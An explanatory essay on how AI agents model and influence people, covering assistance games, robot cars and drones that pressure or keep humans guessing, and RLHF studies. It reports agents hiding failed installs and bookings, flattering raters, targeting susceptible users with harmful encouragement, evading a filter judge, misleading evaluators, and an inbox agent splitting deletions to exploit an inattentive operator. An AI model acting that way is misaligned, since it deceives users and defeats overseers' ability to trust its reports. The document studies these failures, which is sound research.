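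Markkula and Dogar present these lists as hypotheses that still need testing. More training data won't remove the need for those tests, because a machine-learned model doesn't show which parts of human behaviour the outcome depends on. A high average score for predicting drivers is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to plan with.

### Drivers who stopped giving way

An agent's model of people can also go out of date. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 45 people online and ten in person each encountered the same kind of car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car used the two-step method and was rewarded for slowing the person down and penalized for collisions. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing.

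Online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or pass. In-person participants drove with a wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got. This group first practised without the car until everyone reached expert scores, so that later improvement would not simply reflect better driving.

Online, people passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first. When each setting was taken separately, the increase was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout. People rarely gave way at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had priority. The in-person drivers got significantly further by the end in all three settings.

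The merging example suggests why. An autonomous car designed to avoid crashes will pull back if a human driver keeps going. Once drivers learn this, they can keep going and lose nothing, and the prediction that they will brake is wrong. On real roads, it might take drivers longer to start doing this, because a mistake would have worse consequences than losing points. But a fleet of robotaxis usually runs the same software, so a driver could learn the pattern from many cars.

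### Keeping people guessing

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to make the robot harder to predict. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations, and rewarding it for keeping the person unsure of its aims. In the third version, the robot maximises

task reward + λ × H(the person's next belief about the robot)

The person's belief is about whether the robot really wants to coordinate, for example by avoiding a collision. This robot acts to make the person less certain about it, unlike a probing car, which acts to learn about the person. The third version slowed all five types of simulated driver significantly more than the original method or plain noise did.

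The researchers then tested it on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met the original drone and the unpredictable one 25 times each. The original drone always yielded when the person came within a set distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between a larger distance and a smaller one, and spent significantly less time reversing to let people through.

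This supports the remedy less strongly than it seems to. The original drone reversed more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that influence fades. A drone that always used the smaller distance might also have reversed less, and the researchers did not test one.

A later paper, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed human model with one that changes. The robot keeps beliefs about the person's current strategy, such as giving way, and about how that strategy changes between encounters. For example, it might learn that a driver yields to two merges and then speeds up to block the third.

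Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the car: the original, one with random noise and the new one. They met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new car held people back significantly more than either of the others in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Drivers found ways around the noisy car, which suggests that the new car's advantage came from adapting to them and not from randomness alone.

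Participants rated the new car as less predictable than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. People could disagree about whether that counts as a success. The study involved only one car and one person at a time, and the calculation becomes much harder with several people.

### Courtesy, pressure and manipulation

In these experiments, the robot did well when the person gave way. The 2025 paper by Sagheb and colleagues defines influence as robot behaviour that changes what a person does and raises the robot's reward, whether the person gains or loses. The 2022 paper gives the example of a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit, but its experiment rewarded the car for slowing people down, however fast they were driving.

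*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes actions that influence human drivers as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". Sagheb and colleagues argue that a car that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it, but they warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people could make them more aggressive too.

The two-step calculation can't settle this, because it serves whatever objective the designer gives it. Suppose a lorry is close behind the driver, so that braking costs the driver 10 instead of 1. The driver would still brake to avoid losing 100. A car that counts only its own gain would therefore still merge ahead, taking 3 for itself at a cost of 10 to somebody else. A more considerate car could maximise

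V_car + w × V_driver

With w = 1, the agent merges when braking would inconvenience the driver by 1 and waits when it would inconvenience them by 10. Designers or regulators have to choose w, since it depends on what drivers are owed, and data on their behavior show only what they will put up with.

Sometimes the agent's purpose is to help the person it influences. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects to put away. People tend to grasp a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to set it down. The robot turns the mug so that the comfortable grasp is also a good one for putting it on the shelf.

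It also matters whether the person can see what the agent is doing and decline to go along with it.

| What the agent does | Whose objective it serves | Can the person see it and refuse? | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a mug to suit the shelf | The person's | Yes, by grasping it another way | Help |
| Backs up so that a driver can go first | Mainly the driver's | Yes, by waiting | Courtesy |
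| Signals, edges over and pulls back if the driver keeps going | Both | Yes, by keeping going | Negotiation |
| Cuts in so closely that the driver must brake or crash | The agent's | They can see it but can't safely refuse | Pressure |
| Hides whether it will avoid a collision | The agent's | No, because it relies on their not knowing | Manipulation |

One test for manipulation is whether the action would still work if the person knew what the agent was doing and why. The turned mug and the signalled merge both pass. The drone's uncertainty bonus fails, because a person who knew when the drone would yield could walk on. The test isn't enough by itself, because cutting in also passes: the driver brakes however well they understand the car. An agent therefore also has to leave people a safe way to refuse.

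Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence, and that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions. Dragan's work follows that usual preference. In one example, a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles exaggerates its movement to the right so that people can tell which one it will pick up. In user studies, people found it easier to coordinate with robots whose first moves made the rest of the plan clear.

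Some unpredictability seems defensible. Human drivers vary too, and if people know exactly when a car will give way, they can easily exploit it. But leaving someone unsure whether a machine will hit them is a serious harm to accept for a faster crossing. There may be better ways to avoid getting stuck, since a car can be assertive and still make its intentions clear. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), a study of merging in congested traffic, found that clear positioning could help a car merge successfully, and that cooperative slowing and decisive action when time was short could increase the other driver's trust.

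An agent can use the same calculation on its own operator. Suppose an inbox agent predicts that its operator would refuse one request to delete 400 emails but approve ten requests to delete 40 each, because the operator would stop reading by the third. An agent that only wants an emptier inbox will send the ten requests, while one that aims to keep the emails the operator cares about can use the same prediction to send one short list with the doubtful emails at the top. An agent trained on people's ratings may learn to exploit people's reactions, as the first agent does, even if nobody gives it an explicit model of how people react.

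## What changes when the person is also adapting to the agent?

In the merging example, the car predicts how a driver will react, and the driver simply reacts. Operators often also consider how the robot will interpret their actions. Someone who knows that a robot arm is learning may push it much further from a laptop than necessary, to make clear that it should keep away. If the robot takes the push literally, it will then stay further away than the person wants. How the robot should interpret a push therefore depends on how people choose their pushes, which depends partly on how they expect the robot to interpret them.

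### One objective and two players

Researchers model a person and an agent adapting to each other as an assistance game. The off-switch game is a small example, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the general version. At the start, the person sees the objective θ, while the agent knows only how likely each θ is. At every step, both act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the agent's. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

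An agent can share a person's reward without copying their desires. If it watches somebody make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for them rather than learn to want coffee.

The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

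Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well, even when those aren't the best way to do the task.

### Was that a lesson or just a walk?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses an example with two options. A robot doesn't know whether it may cross a lawn, and it watches a person take the pavement. If the lawn is forbidden, everybody takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching the robot always crosses the lawn, because only that shows the robot that crossing is allowed.

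Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that crossing the lawn is allowed, then sees the person keep to the pavement. If it assumes ordinary behaviour, its confidence falls to 33%. If it expects teaching, its confidence falls to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the lawn if that were allowed. The robot that expects teaching learns more from the same walk, but if the person was just walking, it may now be wrongly certain that crossing the lawn is not allowed.

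That certainty also stops it from asking. Suppose that walking round an allowed lawn loses 3, crossing a forbidden one loses 10, and a question costs 0.5. At 33%, the robot expects to lose 1 by walking round, so it asks. At zero, it walks round without asking. Averaged over both kinds of lawn, the losses are:

| | The person is teaching | The person isn't teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The robot expects teaching | 0 | 0.75 |
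| The robot assumes ordinary behaviour | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Wrongly expecting the person to teach lowers the reward by 0.75, while failing to expect teaching lowers it by only 0.25. Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake never gives a better result than the second in any game where the person and the robot share a reward. The proof assumes that each robot acts optimally given the behaviour it expects from the person, and that a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well when the person teaches as when they behave ordinarily.

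They checked this against routes that 60 people had taken in an earlier experiment, across a grid with three tile colours that could each be safe or dangerous. The experimenters had told some of the participants that a learner would study their route. The robot that expected teaching identified the safe colours significantly less often when people weren't teaching than the ordinary robot did when they were. More surprisingly, it did no better than the ordinary robot even when people were trying to teach. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary walker. Simulations suggested that this mixture explained only part of the result, so real teaching probably differs from the model in other ways too.

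### A convention that takes one move

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the robot that expects the person to teach it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives that a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Somebody who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and somebody who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in "wide" rises only to 33%. The robot then puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Its belief wouldn't rise any further if it assumed the person was more reliable. The person couldn't do better by starting on top either, because that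 would spoil the wide shape.

The paper's method has the robot reason one round further. A person who wants the tall shape can start on top, which nobody who wanted the wide shape would do. If people who want the tall shape use that signal, only someone who wants the wide shape would place a block at the side, so seeing one there raises the robot's belief in "wide" from 20% to 100%. The calculation grows only in proportion to the number of objectives times the number of actions each player has, whereas assistance games in general are far too hard to solve exactly during a task.

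Lazarski and Fisac prove that the resulting policies are optimal if both players are fully rational, every objective has its own signal, and signalling costs nothing. The paperclip example does not meet the last condition, because the lesson costs 0.02. Their test used calculations for this one building task, with various starting beliefs and levels of reliability, and involved no people.

They argue that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. In the example, suppose 80% of people want the tall shape. The ordinary robot always builds it, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. The robot that expects teaching is right every time with people who teach, but only 60% of the time with people who don't, because it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. It therefore does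 better overall only if more than half of people teach. However, a person who wants the wide shape could learn the convention after a failure or two, whereas nothing they could learn would help with the ordinary robot.

### Learning while helping

Many systems first learn an objective from demonstrations and then act alone to pursue it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of an assistance game, with a learning phase followed by a phase in which only the robot acts. In the full game, the agent keeps learning while it helps. It decides whether to ask, wait or do something useful by comparing the expected value of each option under its current belief.

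Suppose an agent is helping to build a house and thinks the person is equally likely to want brick or wooden walls. Each correct block adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 1, so guessing gains nothing on average. Asking a question subtracts 2 points. If the person will start on the walls after one more move, waiting to see which material they use loses 1 point, so the agent should wait. If they won't start for three moves, waiting loses 3 points, so the agent should ask. But if the foundation still needs digging, the agent can dig during those three moves, because both kinds of wall need a foundation. An agent that had to finish learning before it acted couldn't do this.

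### Building houses in Minecraft

Comparing every possible future like this soon becomes impractical. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made exact solutions exponentially faster to compute by using the fact that the person already knows the objective. Even so, studies had used fewer than 20 possible objectives until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

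In their game, based on Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

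AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search ahead, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go, by simulating the results of different moves. It then learns from the moves that the search favours. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

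The assistant also needed to train with a realistic simulation of a person. Simulated people who built nearly optimally finished much faster than real people, and assistants trained with these simulations did worst. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of five real people recorded over 18 sessions.

Sixteen new people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

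These results show that an agent can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about what somebody wants, but not that it will ask good questions, because the players could only move, place blocks and remove blocks. The definition of an assistance game also requires the two policies to be chosen together, whereas the assistant was trained against a fixed human model.

### Guarantees when both sides learn

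In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let both players learn. In each round, the person sees the current objective and acts, the assistant sees only that action and replies, and both receive the reward. The person's algorithm works out policies for both players and changes them rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant learns the best reply to each of the person's actions separately.

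Regret is how far the pair's total reward falls short of a benchmark, which here is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, regret grows at about √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a benchmark above 63% unless a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is false.

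The guarantee rests on three strong assumptions. The person's preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant usually has only what people tell it. Finally, the person has to follow the paper's algorithm.

### When the best advice makes things worse

People often ignore advice, and an assistant that doesn't account for this can do harm. In an example adapted from *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026), a hiker can take a valley path, worth 0.5, or a ridge path that leads to a fork, where the correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Without advice, the hiker takes the valley path, and would pick a turn at random at the fork.

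The best possible route is along the ridge and then the correct turn, so an assistant that considers only the task suggests both. If the hiker follows each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise does what they would have done alone, the result is worth

(1 − α)/2 + α²

At α = 0.3, this is 0.44, less than the 0.5 the hiker would get without help, because the assistant sometimes persuades the hiker to take the ridge but then fails to persuade them at the fork. Suggesting the ridge helps only if α is above 0.5.

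Dieckow and Murena have the assistant estimate how often a person accepts suggestions and what they do when they reject one, then recommend what will work best for that person. In grid-world tests with simulated users who followed at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move for the task, and it matched one that knew the user's habits from the start. Its performance suffered most when it greatly overestimated how often users would follow its suggestions. When users grew less receptive over time, an assistant that was allowed to stay silent saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) similarly describes an assistant that learns a person's objective and biases while advising them.

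### A helpful agent that hides things

An agent that shares its operator's objective often has no reason to hide anything. Suppose an agent tries to install some software, with an even chance of success, while error messages are switched off. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. An operator who can't tell whether it worked should skip the experiment, for a value of 0. If the agent switches the messages on, the operator can run the experiment only when it will work, for an average value of 0.5. A helpful agent therefore switches them on, even though they will reveal any failure of its own.

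Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that this isn't always so. By their definition, an agent interferes with observations when it chooses an action that gives the operator less information than another action with the same effect on the world. In their main example, an operator asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The agent knows which versions are compatible with the operator's other programs, but the operator doesn't. If the agent can't send a message, the best it can do is delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the operator picks will work.

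The incentive disappears if the agent can freely tell the operator everything it knows, or if it knows nothing that the operator doesn't. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even in agents that can write to their users. An operator who knew that the agent always removed all and only the incompatible versions would learn more from the short list than from the full one. But the operator has to know that rule, and a shortened list doesn't show why the agent removed versions.

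The agent may also hide things to find out what the operator wants. Suppose an operator is choosing between two computers that differ only in a minor detail. If the agent makes one of them appear to have a graphics processor, the choice will reveal whether the operator prefers a computer with one, and the agent can use that information in later jobs. Here the incentive to hide things disappears if the agent and operator can exchange messages freely.

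Even effortless communication doesn't help if the operator makes mistakes in choosing. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, an operator who reads the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and nearly always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. An operator who reads the summary treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. The agent should therefore show the summary, even though the manual contains more information.

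This small advantage depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way that noisy rationality describes, and the researchers tested only simulated choices. They suggest that agents could disclose when they withhold something and let users override that decision. For the CUDA list, the agent could note that it has hidden four incompatible versions and include a button to show them.

### Whose strategy, and whose objective?

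An optimal pair of policies is one that a designer would choose if they could program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person. Even two perfectly rational players can fail if they have settled on different conventions. An operator who has learned how an agent interprets their corrections may have to relearn this after a software update.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn by trying different options. In these simulations, an agent that wrongly assumed people already knew the best option, and chose it except for random mistakes, could leave them worse off than no assistance. An agent that modelled their learning correctly helped all four types of imperfect learner.

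The standard model also has only one person. Suppose two people share an office, and one wants it at 18 °C and the other at 22 °C. An agent that assumes a single operator may treat their requests as coming from one erratic person who wants 20 °C. If it averages the two requests, the person who prefers 18 °C can get it by asking for 14 °C, and the other can then get 22 °C back by asking for 30 °C. Their different objectives give them a reason to mislead the agent that a single person who shares its objective would not have.

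Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives as a possible extension, and compare the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead to good results when people pursue their own interests. If three people share the office, for example, the agent could use the middle request. Nobody could then gain by exaggerating, but the agent would ignore how much each person minds the cold.

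## What happens when an agent is trained to win approval?

The office thermostat treats each request as evidence of what somebody wants. Developers often use people's responses more directly, turning each one into a score and adjusting the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The warehouse robot that loses a point for every "stop" is a crude example, and many language models are trained in a more elaborate way.

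A rater's score depends on what they saw, what they assumed about the rest, and how they felt at the time. An agent can raise it by doing better work, but also by hiding a failure or flattering the rater. Because training uses only the score, it reinforces all of these in the same way. An agent that happens to try something misleading and gets a higher score will do it more often, even if it never planned to deceive anyone.

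### The dog that never went indoors

An agent can also exploit praise without misleading anyone, because of how the praise adds up. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without walking through the garden. Participants watched one move at a time and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

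Suppose a dog walks a six-step loop along the path and back through the flowers to where it started. Its owner praises four of the steps, including the one out of the flowers, and scolds the dog for the other two. If praise counts as +1 and scolding as -1, each lap earns the dog 2 points. A dog that wants as much praise as possible will keep walking the loop and never go inside.

In the experiment, people's responses to six moves that formed such a loop added up to 1.2 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to no response at all, so they weren't assuming that dogs ignore future rewards. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day the dog walked the whole loop in front of them, and 24 of them still gave it more praise than punishment.

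Four years later, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 180 people train dogs run by programs that really learned. Some programs treated praise as a sign that the last step was correct, and people taught them the whole task. The others were built to collect as much praise as possible. These dogs learned to stay on the path, but kept going back for more praise instead of entering the house. People did not respond by praising them less.

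A simulated teacher successfully taught the task to every program by giving a large reward at the door and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path. But few people teach this way without being told to. They use praise to comment on individual steps, so it is a mistake for a program to treat that praise as a reward to be won.

### A hand in front of the camera

The dog's owner could see everything it did, but people judging an agent sometimes have only a camera's view. OpenAI's 2017 *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that people were teaching to grasp objects by judging its behaviour on screen. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

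Some hand positions looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, people approved of them, and training made those positions more common. None of this required the robot to know that there was a camera. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, but a fix like that depends on someone noticing the problem first.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when raters see only part of what an agent did. In RLHF, a standard way of training language models, the agent trains to score highly with a reward model built from people's comparisons. If those people judge from incomplete observations, the agent learns to make its work look as good as possible to them.

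In the main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, and the rater sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1, and installing CUDA successfully adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent also hides the error message. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater considers two explanations equally likely: the agent hid a failure, for a total of −5, or it never tried to install CUDA, for a total of 1. The rater therefore values the log at the average, −2.

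| What the agent does | If CUDA would install | If CUDA would fail | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 11 | −5, but looks like −2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1, but looks like −2 | 1, but looks like −2 | 1 | −2 |

An agent gets the highest ratings by hiding its errors, even though logging them is the best policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the agent's work by more than if it had logged the errors, and the agent scores higher. The helpful agent that removed incompatible versions from a list also hid information, but it did so because the shorter list led its operator to a better choice.

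Raters could be more suspicious of silence. In this example, hiding errors stops improving the agent's rating once raters think there is more than an 83% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. But suspicion can also make the agent take bad risks. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater would value this at −4.4. Openly trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5, and the rater would value it correctly. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the open attempt shows the rater that the agent isn't hiding anything.

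A trusting rater encourages the agent to hide failures, while a suspicious one encourages it to show off its effort. Lang and colleagues call the second problem overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. When installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, no level of suspicion in the rater leads the agent to the right choice.

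The two failures come from a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best to raters differs from the policy that is actually best in both apparent and true value, it looks better but is worse, so it has a larger gap between the two values. Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same log, raters must overestimate this policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The increase in overestimation is called deceptive inflation, and the decrease in underestimation is called overjustification.

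The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from raters who are noisily rational about what they believe happened and who don't know the agent's habits. If they knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true averages would match. Real raters may learn some of an agent's habits, but those habits change as training continues.

### Training on simulated users

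The theory doesn't show how easily a real language model would learn to do this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the user to give in |
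| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and dislikes hearing about errors | Hide the fact that the booking failed |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away their views, and likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

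At the start, the model rarely behaved badly except in some of its advice. The highest-rated replies were often ones that its safety training discouraged, and it could find them only by producing them at random. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

An invented example shows how a rare behaviour can spread so fast. Suppose that after a failed booking, falsely confirming it scores 5 points more than admitting the failure, and the model initially lies one time in a thousand. One common form of training multiplies the odds of lying by exp(η × 5) in each round, where η is the step size. With η = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of about 12 each round, so the model lies 1.2% of the time after one round, 13% after two and 64% after three. The researchers' method differs in detail, but it also reinforces whatever scores well.

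In the booking setting, the model used a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The model learned three ways to avoid reporting the error. It told users that the booking had gone through, asked them for more information as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk them out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The false confirmations resemble the hidden errors in Lang and colleagues' example. A user who rates the conversation before discovering that there is no booking will reward the model for the false confirmation.

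In the therapy setting, the user could read everything relevant. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught. The user's rating was misleading because he wanted permission and rewarded the model for giving it.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people in therapy would presumably not reward such a reply, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users gave sensible feedback, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate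 advice.

If the model had to treat all users alike, training would penalize encouragement, because 98% of users aren't susceptible. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 5 with susceptible users and lowers it by 5 with everyone else. Encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 4.8. But if a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others, then by Bayes' rule a user whose notes contain it has a 65% chance of being susceptible. Encouraging that user raises the expected rating by about 1.5. The model doesn't have to do this calculation, because training rewards it for responding to the phrase.

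The notes made susceptible users easy to spot, but Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible. A model could use any cue that correlates with susceptibility. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might have many such cues, whereas a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If the model behaves badly with 2% of users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests can miss it too. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Even models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed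 no difference.

When a trained model could reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It had not used a scratchpad in training. This suggests that a monitor looking for openly hostile reasoning would miss most of these cases. It doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate users, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

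### Safety data and judges

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

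The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits didn't add up when they were combined.

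In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which avoided the error, earned good ratings and still got past the filter's judge. This behaviour is arguably worse, because a traveller without a ticket will eventually discover the lie, while someone who has decided to stay at home may never suspect anything.

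Filtering also failed in a less obvious way. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge could usually recognise harmful replies and removed many of them. But the model, trained only on conversations the judge had passed, still learned to produce replies that the same judge would call harmful. Training on borderline examples was enough to cause this.

No real person gave feedback in any of these experiments, which is their main limitation. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and two of the settings were openly unrealistic. In one, the booking tool kept failing, and in the other, harmful choices led to pleasant experiences. Language models also measured much of the harm. The experiments therefore can't show how often such behaviour would arise with real users.

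They do show that a model can find and exploit this kind of feedback if it exists, and the 2% result means that it doesn't have to be common. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, however. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models were not noticeably more harmful.

### People with three minutes to decide

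In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people could judge a model's answers as accurately after RLHF as before it. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers knew the correct answers and had full sets of tests for the programs.

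Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward learned from judgments of similar arguments, and another with one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

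| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their work more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures aren't the result of a change in which questions the model failed.

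An approval also became weaker evidence that a program worked. Suppose half of all programs are correct and people approve 80% of the correct ones. An approved program then has a 73% chance of being correct if people also approve 29.6% of the faulty ones, but only a 63% chance if they approve 47.9% of them. A developer who tracked approval alone would have seen the programming model's score rise by 14 points.

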